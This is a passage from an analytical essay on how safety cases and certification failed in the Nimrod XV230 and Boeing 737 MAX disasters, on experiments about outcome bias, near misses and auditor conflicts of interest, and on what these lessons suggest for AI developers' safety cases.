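The pressure on the ministry is much better documented. The Review's chapter on it, *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction (1998-2006)*, draws on internal papers and interviews. From 2000 the organisation that supported aircraft in service had a "Strategic Goal" of cutting its output costs by 20% within about five years. The ministry also assumed efficiency savings of 3% a year and kept reorganising. It removed a layer of senior officers from the chain responsible for airworthiness, and George Baber, who led the Nimrod project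 team, told the Review that he felt "abandoned". A former senior RAF officer recalled that by 2004 "you had to be on top of your budget" to get ahead.

The ministry also needed the aircraft. It had planned to retire this version of the Nimrod in 2006, but the replacement was late, and forces in Iraq and Afghanistan depended on the existing fleet. This created much the same pressure as a launch commitment, because finding a serious fault would have been expensive and disruptive. Haddon-Cave concluded that the cuts and reorganisations had distracted Baber and a senior colleague, who gave the safety case less attention than it needed. He thought this partly explained their failures but did not excuse them.

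These findings support distraction as an explanation more than a deliberate trade of safety for money. The coroner had accused the ministry of a "cavalier approach to safety", but Haddon-Cave called the remark unjustified and attributed the fundamental problems to structure, culture and procedure, "not indifference". He judged the making of the safety case more harshly, calling it "a story of incompetence, complacency, and cynicism".

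### How "safe anyway" turned an inquiry into paperwork

Haddon-Cave found that those involved widely assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. Preparing the safety case therefore became a box-ticking exercise. To an engineer who already believes an aircraft is safe, an open hazard can look like a missing document rather than a possible fire that nobody has prevented, so the natural response is to fill the gap in the file.

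The belief that the aircraft was safe may also explain why BAE's staff concealed the gaps in the analysis. They knew it was incomplete, but if they still thought the aircraft safe, hiding unfinished paperwork would have seemed much less serious than hiding a danger. Rationalisation describes QinetiQ's approval poorly, because QinetiQ had not read the reports in which it might have found reasons to approve. It better describes the ministry's rating of H73, because the project team did consider that hazard and found a reassuring category for it.

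Thirty years of flying was weaker evidence of safety than it seemed, because the aircraft and the way they were used had changed. The refuelling equipment, the most probable source of the fuel, had existed in its permanent form only since about 1989, two decades into the aircraft's service. The aircraft were also getting older and harder to maintain, and the military was using them more heavily.

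There had also been warnings. The fleet had leaked fuel in the 1970s and 1980s without causing much alarm, which Haddon-Cave calls, in Vaughan's phrase, the normalisation of deviance. In 1998 an airworthiness team warned of a conflict between shrinking resources and growing demands, and called for managers alert to "the incipient threat to safe standards". The team's concerns were dismissed as "uninformed, crew-room level, emotive comment" in the notes of a meeting that September. In November 2004, with the safety case still unfinished, a hot-air duct ruptured on another Nimrod, XV227. Haddon-Cave thought this should have been a "wake up call".

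Haddon-Cave found that nobody who flew or maintained the aircraft at its home base, RAF Kinloss, had helped to write the safety case, and very few knew it existed. These were the people most likely to challenge the assumption that the aircraft was safe. Safety cases for old military aircraft tended to describe the original design and leave out wear and the way crews actually used the aircraft. The Nimrod safety case also failed to address the lack of fire suppression in the bay, even though keeping fuel so close to heat was obviously dangerous.

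### How the companies and the ministry responded

In its 2009 statement, BAE Systems acknowledged mistakes in the safety review, said it had already applied the lessons, and expressed deep regret for the deaths. The dates suggest that BAE also issued the separate statement in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Statement in response to Haddon-Cave Report into loss of Nimrod XV230*. That statement apologised unreservedly and accepted full responsibility for failings in applying the company's "internal processes and procedures", a milder description than deliberate non-disclosure.

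BAE also said that the cause of the accident "will never finally be determined", according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash*. This is fair about the source of the fuel, since Haddon-Cave could only rank the possibilities, but he wrote that there could be "no doubt" about what had ignited it. QinetiQ asked for time to digest the report and promised to learn from it.

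In the Ministry of Defence's *MOD responds to publication of Nimrod review* (2009), Defence Secretary Bob Ainsworth apologised again for the mistakes made. Baber had already given evidence at the inquest. Army Technology reported that he said mistakes in the hazard assessment had let the fault go undetected, and that putting fuel couplings in the same compartment as a hot-air pipe was a "fundamental design flaw".

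### Haddon-Cave's "risk case"

Haddon-Cave wanted the ministry to keep safety cases but change their purpose and who wrote them. He recommended that the services or their regulator write them in-house, with a major role for the people who flew and maintained the aircraft. Each aircraft type would have a single short document covering its whole life, backed by a single risk register.

He also proposed renaming them "risk cases", to focus attention on managing risk rather than assuming safety. John McDermid and Tim Kelly, safety engineers at the University of York, had advised that a safety case should argue that "the risks are controlled", not that "the system is safe", and should indicate where more work was needed. A writer following this advice could leave a hazard open without weakening the argument, because the document would be partly meant to show which hazards remained open.

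Kelly had described several ways for a safety case to go wrong. One was the "apologetic" case, in which people excuse a known defect to avoid an expensive redesign. Another was a shortage of people who could challenge the assumptions in a case, rather than just write one. He also warned that elaborate diagrams could make a weak argument look convincing.

Lord Cullen's inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash, which reported in 2001, had heard complaints about many of the same faults in railway safety cases. One witness, a former railway inspector, said that auditors followed paper trails and seldom asked whether the safety case was adequate.

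Haddon-Cave says the government accepted almost all of his 84 recommendations. It also set up the Military Aviation Authority (MAA) to regulate military flying. The new name for safety cases did not last. The MAA's manual on them, *MASSC*, still uses the term "safety case", although it has a chapter on the mistakes made with the Nimrod. Britain's nuclear regulator, ONR, lists the same mistakes in an appendix to its guide for inspectors.

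### Does the method itself hide risk?

*Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) describes Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, as probably the best-known critic of safety cases. Her main objection is that they invite confirmation bias. People who have to argue that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is, and to give too little weight to signs that it is not. On this view, more care would have improved the Nimrod safety case, but its authors would still have been arguing for a conclusion fixed in advance.

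Haddon-Cave's findings support part of this criticism. He complained that safety cases tended to give the answer the customer or designer wanted, and called them "self-fulfilling prophesies". He had similar doubts about Goal Structuring Notation, a common way of drawing a safety case as a diagram. The diagram starts with the claim that the system is safe and works down to the evidence, so its author has to take care not to fit the logic to that claim.

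Defenders of safety cases reply that the loss of Nimrod XV230 shows what happens when people use the method badly. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* argues that safety cases are crucial if used effectively, and cites Haddon-Cave's view that a proper one would have saved the aircraft. Haddon-Cave still called safety cases "invaluable" in 2017. But his counterfactual is weaker support than it appears, because any competent search for hazards should have found fuel next to a very hot pipe, whether or not the result was written up as a safety case. And if defenders treat every failure as misuse, no accident can count as evidence against the method.

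Figures on how often safety cases catch dangers that other methods miss would help settle the dispute. Ibrahim Habli, another York safety engineer, raised this problem in *Safety Cases*, where he asked what needs the method serves, how it is supposed to meet them, and which studies could show whether it does. These questions cannot be answered from the Nimrod alone, but it shows that a safety case can make matters worse by reassuring people who would otherwise have had to check for themselves.

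The same dispute has reached AI. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have written safety cases into their safety frameworks, and OpenAI adopted them in 2026. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) object that many of the proposed safety cases concentrate on the moment of deployment. A developer finishes a model, tests it, finds no dangerous behaviour and argues that it is therefore safe to release. Besides testing, aircraft engineers rely on design decisions made years earlier to reduce the chance of harm. Feakins, Habli and Morgan want AI developers to identify hazards before training and to keep the argument up to date until they retire the model. Otherwise, they warn, AI companies could fall into "paper safety", producing documents that merely confirm a decision.

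McDermid and Kelly had warned against trying to reconstruct, years later, the safety case that engineers should have written during development. The Nimrod supports their warning, because its safety case came roughly three decades after the first design flaw, when correcting the design would have meant altering a fleet in constant use. An AI company that starts its safety case after training would be in a similar position, with a finished product and customers waiting.

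Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, makes a more basic objection. He says that safety cases have bad "epistemic effects" and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues answer that a proper safety case is itself a way of collecting evidence about risk throughout development. Their reply addresses the complaint about timing better than the complaint about bias, because their example starts from the goal that the AI system "does not lead to catastrophic impact" and then gathers support for it, which is the structure that worried Haddon-Cave.

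One possible remedy is for reviewers to read a risk case alongside the safety case. Other AI researchers have proposed this, and Feakins and colleagues criticise the idea. They point out that the Ministry of Defence considered risk cases and rejected them, and that risk cases were meant to replace safety cases, not accompany them. That history does not show that reviewing the two together would fail. Someone assigned to argue that the Nimrod was dangerous would naturally have started with the list of open hazards, which included H73.

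## Boeing 737 MAX: approvals shaped by a promise on pilot training

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, killing all 346 people on board. Lion Air flight 610 fell into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019. On both flights, a faulty sensor triggered software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which repeatedly pushed the nose down while the pilots tried to raise it. Boeing had left MCAS out of its pilot manuals.

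Boeing promised airlines that pilots of the previous 737 could move to the MAX without simulator training, and it signed a contract on that basis more than four years before the regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), ruled on the question. The Nimrod team, by contrast, was distracted by an internal savings target.

Most of the evidence below comes from the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The committee's Democratic staff wrote it, drawing on five hearings, two dozen interviews and about 600,000 pages of records. Republicans on the committee called it "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. Its verdicts are harsh, but much of its evidence is Boeing's own emails and minutes, and its findings match those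 of other official reviews on several central points.

### A million dollars an aircraft

In 2011 Airbus was about to sell a more fuel-efficient rival to the 737. Boeing decided to put larger engines on its existing aircraft, which one industry analyst estimated would cost about $3 billion, compared with $10 billion for a new design. In December it signed a contract with Southwest Airlines, the first American customer. The contract required Boeing to cut the price of each aircraft by at least $1 million if the FAA required simulator training for pilots switching to the MAX. By January 2017 Southwest had ordered 200 and had options on 191 more, so a simulator requirement could have cost Boeing between $200 million and $391 million. The committee learned of the clause from Southwest.

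The FAA grades the training pilots need for a new version of an aircraft on a scale from A to E. Boeing wanted no more than Level B, which pilots can complete with lectures or a computer course. Michael Teal, the MAX's chief project engineer, told the committee's staff that Level B was a "design objective".

This gave Boeing a financial reason to resist any change that pilots would have to practise, even one that made the aircraft safer. In 2013 an engineer asked for synthetic airspeed, a computed estimate of speed to compare with the measured one. Managers refused because of the cost and because the feature might have led to simulator training. In May that year, Teal listed 14 unresolved risks and design questions for senior staff. One was that changes linked to MCAS might push training above Level B.

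Boeing then made the promise harder to break by announcing in a July 2014 press release, while the FAA was still questioning the plan, that pilots would not need a simulator course. The following February, its chief technical pilot for the 737 warned that a simulator requirement would be "unrecoverable" for some customers because there were too few simulators. The FAA provisionally accepted Level B in August 2016 and estimated that the course would take about two hours. Boeing gave its technical pilots an award for their part in this. In March 2017, the month the FAA certified the aircraft, the chief technical pilot, Mark Forkner, wrote of simulator training: "Boeing will not allow that to happen."

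Boeing was also under ordinary schedule pressure. Managers kept a countdown clock in a conference room. Keith Leverkuhn, who ran the MAX programme, described the clock to the committee's staff as an "excitement generator". To save money, Boeing cut 2,000 hours from the retesting of the aircraft's electronics in 2012.

### What MCAS was for

The new engines were too large to fit under the wings in the old position, so Boeing mounted them further forward and higher. This changed how the aircraft handled at a high angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. Engine thrust could push the nose up further, and in one test manoeuvre the control column went slack, although FAA rules required its resistance to increase smoothly. Boeing considered adding small metal vanes to the wings, but they did not solve the problem, so it turned to software called MCAS. When a sensor showed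 a high angle of attack, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, a surface on the tail, to bring the nose down.

Boeing had already put a system also called MCAS on an Air Force tanker, with more safeguards. The tanker's version used at least two sensors and moved the stabiliser only once each time it activated. A pilot could stop it by pulling back on the stick. The MAX's version used one sensor at a time, although the aircraft had two, and it could activate repeatedly. To stop it permanently, pilots had to switch off electrical power to the stabiliser.

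### How MCAS passed its reviews

In November 2012 a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and found the result "catastrophic". FAA guidance assumes that pilots respond within four seconds. Boeing recorded this finding in at least six versions of an internal MCAS document between 2015 and 2018. Engineers wrote in it that a typical reaction took about four seconds, but that after ten seconds the crew could not stop the aircraft from going too fast.

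Boeing knew that one test pilot had reacted slowly, but it relied on the typical reaction time. It assumed that pilots would recognise a false activation as a runaway stabiliser, a fault they already trained for, and rated the hazard too low to require a second sensor. One test pilot's slow reaction does not show how often airline crews would be slow, but if a ten-second delay could be catastrophic, Boeing needed to know how long the slowest crews would take, not just the average. Airline pilots would also have to diagnose a fault in a system they did not know existed.

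In May and June 2013 a group of employees discussed what to call the MCAS software. Boeing's tracking database listed the problem as "Every new buzzword represents a company and airline cost". According to the minutes, presenting MCAS as a new function might bring "greater certification and training impact". The group decided to keep the name MCAS inside the company but describe the software to outsiders as an addition to Speed Trim, an existing system that also moved the stabiliser.

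Boeing told the committee that it had not hidden MCAS, and that its staff had repeatedly described it to the FAA by name and as "new". The committee accepts that Boeing gave the FAA such information and that MCAS was technically part of Speed Trim. But describing MCAS as part of Speed Trim seems to have reduced the FAA's scrutiny of it. The Transportation Department's inspector general, who audits the FAA, reported in June 2020 that FAA engineers had not examined MCAS closely because Boeing had presented it as a modification of Speed Trim that would activate only in limited conditions. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by a panel of experts from the FAA, NASA and foreign regulators, describes how separate groups received fragments of information about MCAS. The panel thought that if FAA staff had understood the whole system, they would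 probably have demanded an "issue paper", a formal study of an unusual feature. None of the FAA's 88 issue papers for the MAX was specifically about MCAS.

In December 2015 a Boeing engineer asked by email whether MCAS was "vulnerable to single AOA [angle-of-attack] sensor failures". MCAS was vulnerable, and Boeing did not change it. These sensors stick out from the fuselage, where birds and ground equipment can hit them. The committee cites CNN's count of at least 216 reports since 2004 of sensors that had failed or had to be repaired, replaced or adjusted.

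Boeing then made MCAS more powerful because test pilots had found that the MAX handled badly when close to stalling at low speed. On 30 March 2016 Leverkuhn and Teal approved a redesign that let MCAS work at low speeds and move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees, about four times the original limit of 0.6 degrees. Later that morning Forkner wrote to an FAA official asking for permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The official, who did not know about the redesign, agreed. The committee could not establish whether Forkner knew about the redesign when he wrote.

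Boeing did not repeat its analysis of what would happen if MCAS failed. Teal told the committee's staff that, when he approved the redesign, he did not know that MCAS relied on one sensor, that it could activate repeatedly, or that a test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to react. He said he had relied on the programme's engineers, none of whom reported to him. This is a clear example of structural secrecy, because other people at Boeing had all three facts on file.

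Boeing says that it told the FAA about the wider speed range many times and that FAA staff saw the new version in flight tests. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that Boeing had not updated the certification plans, or some of the safety documents, to describe the change.

The last good chance to catch the fault before certification came in June 2016, when MCAS worked against a test pilot who was trying to adjust the stabiliser. The engineer who had asked about the single sensor raised the risk of faulty readings. A colleague replied that "MCAS shuts down immediately" in such a case, which was wrong. Another engineer asked whether repeated activation was a safety issue. The reply was "I don't think this is safety", except that a pilot could fight MCAS and end up with the stabiliser badly out of position. The crews in both crashes later faced this situation. Those at a review meeting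 on 22 June found "no real requirement violation" and saw no need to redesign MCAS to handle a false sensor reading. Boeing later explained that its experts had expected crews to manage the fault with well-understood techniques.

### When the manufacturer's staff act for the regulator

The engineer who asked these questions in 2015 and 2016 was supposed to be acting for the FAA. Under delegated certification, the FAA authorises some of a manufacturer's employees to check on the agency's behalf that designs meet its rules. By November 2016 it had delegated 79 of the 91 certification plans for the MAX to Boeing. The FAA had at first kept the approval of two safety analyses that covered MCAS, but it handed one to Boeing in December 2016 and the other in January 2017. The second came back stamped "rejected" because it needed corrections, and at the same time the FAA gave Boeing the authority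 to approve the corrected version.

The committee found four occasions when these authorised representatives failed to represent the FAA's interests on the MAX. One representative agreed to the 2013 plan to describe MCAS as part of Speed Trim. At least four knew about the slow reaction in the simulator, and the committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA. Boeing says no rule required it to share the result, and the committee accepts that some of the conduct it criticises broke no regulation.

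In November 2016 Boeing surveyed its authorised representatives. Of those who replied, 39% said they perceived "undue pressure" and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. A whistleblower gave the committee the results. The survey measured perceptions and cannot show that pressure changed any particular finding. According to Insurance Journal (2019), the joint panel also found signs of "undue pressures" on these employees, and found too few FAA specialists on the project. AIN's *Review Panel Faults FAA, Boeing in Max Certification Report* (2019) quotes the panel on the FAA's "limited involvement", which left the agency unable to judge Boeing's proposals for certifying MCAS.

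Delegation puts the check close to the people who know the design best. This partly worked here, because an authorised representative noticed the weakness that later contributed to both crashes. But he took his concern to colleagues who wanted to finish the programme, and it went no further. AI companies that assess their own models face a similar problem. The FAA's independence was also in doubt. In a draft survey of its safety staff from February 2020, 49% of respondents thought safety concerns would not be addressed, and 43% thought the agency delegated too much.

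### Flying on after Lion Air

The day before flight 610 crashed, the same aircraft had the same fault on another flight. A third pilot who happened to be in the cockpit worked out the problem and told the crew to switch off power to the stabiliser. The captain reported several warnings afterwards but not this step, so the crew of flight 610 did not learn of it, and MCAS pushed the aircraft's nose down more than 20 times during their flight.

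About a week after the crash, Boeing and the FAA issued advice to pilots on false sensor readings that could push the nose down. Neither named MCAS, and the FAA had deleted a reference to it from its draft. Boeing described the system to airlines on 10 November, after they asked about it.

In December the FAA estimated that, without a fix, the MAX fleet could have 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, killing more than 2,900 people. It let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software, and said repeatedly between the crashes that it did not have the data to justify grounding them.

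The estimate may have looked tolerable because Boeing expected to have the fix long before the end of the fleet's life. If the fleet flew for 40 years, a figure used here only for illustration, 15 crashes would average one every 32 months, and they would be less frequent at first, when fewer aircraft were flying. But the MAX had already crashed once in its first 17 months of service. Although a single crash is weak evidence of a rate, it gave the FAA reason to suspect that its estimate was too low. Ali Bahrami, the FAA's head of aviation safety, said in an interview a year later that he was not familiar with the details of the analysis.

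That same December, Boeing told the FAA that it had not repeated its failure analysis after the 2016 redesign. FAA staff began their own detailed review of MCAS in January 2019, and according to the inspector general, this was the first time the agency had a complete picture of how the system worked. In a draft dated 8 February, they reported no breaches of the rules but noted some assumptions that Boeing had made and the FAA had accepted.

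Boeing was still defending the training promise. On 30 January it wrote to the FAA that its reasons for leaving MCAS out of the manual remained "valid". It also asked for training on the system to be set at Level A, which pilots could complete by reading. The FAA warned on 1 March that Level A might not be enough. Flight 302 crashed nine days later. The FAA grounded the MAX on 13 March, after China, the European Union and Canada had done so.

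Boeing and the FAA have both suggested that the certification followed the rules. The inspector general largely agreed in a second report, published in February 2021. According to CAPA's *US DoT finds weaknesses in US FAA certification and delegation processes* (2021), he found that both had followed the established process, but that gaps in the FAA's guidance had led to a "significant misunderstanding" of MCAS. Following the rules may protect people from blame, but it cannot show that they had good evidence that the aircraft was safe.

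### Concealment and sincere belief

Some people at Boeing knowingly withheld information. The minutes from 2013 are strong evidence of this, because they record one description for insiders and another for outsiders, with a commercial reason for the difference. Boeing also knew from August 2017 that a light meant to warn pilots when the two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed did not work on more than 80% of MAX aircraft. An authorised representative agreed to postpone the repair until 2020. Boeing drafted a notice to airlines but did not send it, and a year later it gave Lion Air a manual that described the light as if it worked. FAA rules did not require the light, but once it was part of the approved design, Boeing had to deliver it in working order.

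Forkner's messages show how much the training promise was worth to Boeing. In December 2017 he wrote of his efforts to talk airlines out of simulator training, "I save this company a sick amount of $$$$." In November 2016, after finding in a simulator that MCAS now worked at low speeds, he told a colleague that he had "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)". If this was sincere, he had not known about the redesign when he asked the FAA to take MCAS out of the manual, but that does not explain why he did not correct the record afterwards.

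The courts did not resolve the question. In January 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS. It agreed to pay $2.5 billion, most of it in compensation to airlines, under an agreement that deferred its prosecution for conspiracy to defraud the United States. Prosecutors charged one of the pilots, Forkner, with fraud, and a Texas jury acquitted him in March 2022. In 2024 the Justice Department decided that Boeing had broken the agreement. Boeing then agreed to plead guilty, but a judge rejected the plea deal. The department later settled without a conviction, and in November 2025 the judge dismissed the case at the department's request, over the objections of victims' families. Forkner's acquittal means only that prosecutors did not prove their case against him, and no trial tested Boeing's admission. DeFazio and Larsen (2022), the congressmen who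 led the House inquiry, complained that the FAA was also reluctant to consider civil penalties.

None of this shows that people at Boeing thought the aircraft was likely to crash. In emails to one another in June 2016, engineers gave much the same reasons that the company later gave Congress, even though they had no audience to impress. They asked about the right hazards but accepted weak or mistaken answers. This fits rationalisation, though it could also have been engineering error. The training promise is a reason to suspect more than error, because a serious answer to either of their questions might have meant a redesign or more training. Neither concealment nor rationalisation fits Teal well, because he did not know the relevant facts.

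The committee wrote that it was "difficult to know" whether Boeing's silence about MCAS was deliberate deception or poor judgement. It was probably both. An employee who sincerely believed that MCAS was harmless could hide its novelty without feeling that he was hiding a danger, as may have happened with the Nimrod's open hazards. Hiding the novelty of MCAS then prevented the outside scrutiny that might have shown him he was wrong.

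### The 2020 reform

Boeing changed MCAS to compare both sensors and to stop activating repeatedly. The reliance on a single sensor and the repeated commands were the first two safety issues on the FAA's list. In January 2020, Boeing recommended simulator training for all MAX pilots, giving up the promise it had defended for eight years.

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. It requires manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information to the FAA, which would cover much of what Boeing had been free to withhold. It allows penalties for supervisors who interfere with employees doing work the FAA has delegated to them. It also bars the FAA from delegating the approval of a critical design feature until the agency has checked the assumptions about how pilots will behave.

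The law still allowed the FAA to delegate certification work to Boeing. In *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight*, auditors from the Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General doubted that the FAA could yet reliably identify serious risks in the Boeing unit that did this work. The FAA accepted all 14 of their recommendations. Boeing said it had already made progress on several, according to Fierce Sensors' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight*.

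Investigators for the Republican-led Senate Commerce Committee examined how the FAA tested the repaired aircraft. Drawing on whistleblowers' accounts, they concluded that Boeing had "inappropriately influenced" simulator tests of how quickly pilots reacted to an MCAS failure. A wrong assumption about reaction times had already contributed to two crashes.

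## Experiments on near misses and paid auditors

Anyone who studies Challenger, the Nimrod or the 737 MAX already knows that people died, which can distort their judgement in two ways. Hindsight bias makes an outcome seem more predictable than it was. Outcome bias leads people to think worse of a decision because it ended badly, even when they know exactly what the decision-maker knew.

Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, ran five studies in which undergraduates read about medical decisions and gambles that other people had made under uncertainty, and learned how each one turned out. The students then rated the quality of the thinking, the competence of the person who decided, or their own willingness to let that person decide for them. They gave higher ratings when the outcome was good, even though they understood that they already had all the relevant information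 available to the decision-maker, so the outcome was not further evidence of how good the decision was. An outcome can be fair evidence when the evaluator lacks some of that information, as when a patient's death suggests that a doctor overlooked something.

The first of the five studies had only 20 participants. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) reports an online repeat with 692 people, following a plan registered in advance, that found the same bias. FORRT's *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, a page in an atlas of replication attempts, lists this as a successful replication and includes no other attempts.

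In an experiment, researchers can give two groups the same decision, change only the pressure or the outcome, and compare the answers. They can also study approvals that no accident followed.

### When luck passes for good management

Outcome bias also leads people to overrate decisions that turned out well by luck. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008), Dillon and Tinsley asked students and NASA employees and contractors to rate a project manager whose decisions had led to a successful mission, a failure or a near miss. Participants rated the manager about as highly after a near miss as after a success, and much lower after a failure.

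Dillon and Tinsley then gave two groups the same data on failures, and gave one of them an extra paragraph about earlier near misses. That group was more likely to choose the riskier option. Dillon and Tinsley explain this by distinguishing the risk people calculate from the risk they feel. Someone can know the odds of failure and still feel safer because nothing went wrong last time.

A safe outcome is some evidence of safety, but further details about it can turn it into a reason for alarm. Suppose engineers think a rocket part is equally likely to be a good design, which fails once in 100 launches, or a bad one, which fails once in 10. The chance of failure on the next launch is then 5.5%. If they learn only that one launch did not fail, the chance drops to 5.3%. But suppose they also expect to find damage without failure on 3% of launches with the good design and 30% with the bad one.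 If they recover the part and find such damage, the bad design becomes ten times as likely as the good one, and the chance of failure on the next launch rises to about 9%.

Whether a near miss makes people more cautious seems to depend on how they interpret it. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, used scenarios about a hurricane, a cruise and an oil rig in the path of a storm. People who saw a near miss as a disaster that did not happen underestimated the danger and took more risks, while those who saw it as a disaster that almost happened were more inclined to take precautions. At the pump company described earlier, the same restart could be reported as "a nurse noticed within a minute" or "luckily, a nurse was in the room".

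These experiments used imagined hazards. Two researchers worked on both papers, so the second is not an independent check on the first. BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies*, a university press release, describes a study that used NASA's own records of anomalies on unmanned missions from 1989 to 2010. NASA was better at recognising near misses when its leaders stressed the importance of the project and of safety. This is only a correlation. Leaders may talk more about safety after an accident, when their staff are more alert anyway.

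### Auditors who could not correct their own bias

Financial auditors, like a company's internal safety reviewers, judge the work of the organisation that pays them. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006) argued in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* that professionals in this position are often unaware of how much it has compromised them. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010) tested this idea in three experiments, published in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*.

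The first experiment involved 139 auditors from one of the four largest accounting firms in the United States, nine of whom later withdrew their answers. Each auditor read five problems that accounting rules did not clearly settle. Half read that the company whose accounts they were judging had hired them, and the other half read that an outside investor had. Auditors who imagined working for the company approved its accounts 29% of the time, compared with 21% for those who imagined working for an investor. If the role had made no difference, a gap this large would appear by chance in about one in 27 experiments. Years of experience did not affect the answers.

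The auditors also worked out their own figures for each problem, and those working for the company again reached more favourable ones. This result is uncertain. The paper gives a p-value of 0.081, above the usual threshold of 0.05, but the test statistic printed beside it implies a p-value of about 0.046, so either the p-value or the statistic is probably a misprint.

The participants had unusual reasons to be careful. They had all recently left the accounting firm Arthur Andersen after a criminal conviction brought it down, and the consent form they signed was headed "Auditor independence and bias". An imaginary employer still influenced them, but the auditors rejected the accounts about three-quarters of the time, so the role seems to have changed the answer in only a small share of cases.

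This experiment cannot show whether the auditors believed their own approvals. The second experiment was designed to find out, using 112 volunteers in groups of four. In each group, a buyer and a seller, each advised by an agent, negotiated the price of a company. After giving their advice, the agents wrote down valuations that only the experimenter would see. Each agent earned an extra $3 if their valuation came within $3 million of the figure chosen by a panel of eight accounting and finance professors, which was $14 million.

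In private, the sellers' agents valued the company at $17.6 million on average and the buyers' agents at $9.8 million, which suggests that they had not merely been exaggerating for their clients. When the experimenters asked about bias, the agents admitted to some but greatly underestimated it. The buyers' agents thought their role had lowered their valuations by about $0.13 million, but their valuations were $4.2 million below the professors'.

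The third experiment repeated this with another 112 volunteers and produced a smaller gap, $16.5 million against $11.3 million. The agents could also bet that their figure was within $1.5 million of the professors' figure. Fifty-seven percent took the bet, but only 25% were close enough to win.

The private valuations are good evidence for rationalisation, because the agents had a reason to be accurate and still gave partisan answers. Moore and colleagues acknowledge that the agents may instead have wanted to stay consistent with what they had already said in public. The incentive for accuracy was also small, and nobody risked prosecution for a wrong answer.

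In the second experiment, some agents received a fixed fee, some shared in their client's result and some hoped for future business. The type of fee made no significant difference to their private valuations, so having a client seems to have been enough to create the bias. But there were only about nine agents for each combination of role and fee, so the experiment could easily have missed a real difference.

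### When a small fine becomes a price

Penalties for misconduct may backfire if they are too weak. Tenbrunsel and Messick (1999), in *Sanctioning Systems, Decision Frames, and Cooperation*, ran three studies of dilemmas in which people chose whether to cooperate. In the first two, people cooperated less under weak penalties than under none. The second study suggested that this happened because the penalties led people to see the choice as a business decision rather than an ethical one. Tenbrunsel and Messick later called this shift ethical fading.

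For example, a company preparing a launch might face a $1 million fine for skipping a safety test, with a 10% chance of being caught, which makes the expected cost $100,000. A manager who had never thought of the test as optional might now compare that figure with a $5 million loss from delay. A weak fine could therefore help turn managers into the amoral calculators that regulators hoped to deter.

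The second study repeated the main finding of the first, but the same researchers ran both, and their participants faced artificial dilemmas. A professional engineer may have a stronger sense of duty, which a small fine would be less likely to displace. But the fine could also reduce an engineer's motivation more, because more of that motivation came from moral commitment in the first place.

### Who pays the auditor

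The best field evidence comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment, run with the state's environmental regulator, that changed who chose the auditors, who paid them and who checked their work.

Since 1996, Gujarat had required many of its most polluting plants to submit a yearly audit. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. The auditor had to visit three times a year, measure the plant's air and water pollution, and report to both the plant and the regulator. The system had safeguards on paper. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years and could strike off those who filed inaccurate reports, and a firm could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row.

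By the time of the experiment, the regulator, the auditors and the plants agreed that the reports were unreliable. Plants paid an average of 24,000 rupees (about $480) for an audit, although a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of plant, cost about 40,000. Many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements they reported.

The experiment covered 473 plants in two industrial regions. The researchers randomly assigned about half of them to a new system and chose each of these plants' auditors at random. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, whatever the report said. Staff from engineering colleges then made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, typically about ten days after the auditor's visit. In the second year, the fee depended on how well an auditor's readings matched these back-checks. The more accurate half earned 52,500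 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Late in the second year, the colleges also back-checked a sample of plants under the old system, without warning the plants' auditors. The auditors had reported that 93% of these plants met the legal limit for particles in boiler smoke, but the back-checks found 59% over the limit. The table shows that the auditors' readings were also suspiciously close together.

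| Particle readings between 75% and 100% of the limit | Auditors' reports | Back-checks |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | 73% | 19% |
| New system | 39% | 14% |

The back-checks also found more very clean plants than the auditors had reported. An auditor who only wanted to please clients would have had no reason to make a clean plant look dirtier. Duflo and colleagues suggest that writing down a figure just under the limit was cheaper than taking a measurement.

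Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The new system cut this by about 80%, to roughly 5%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more pollution at the plants where the new rules applied, which is strong evidence that the rules changed how auditors behaved.

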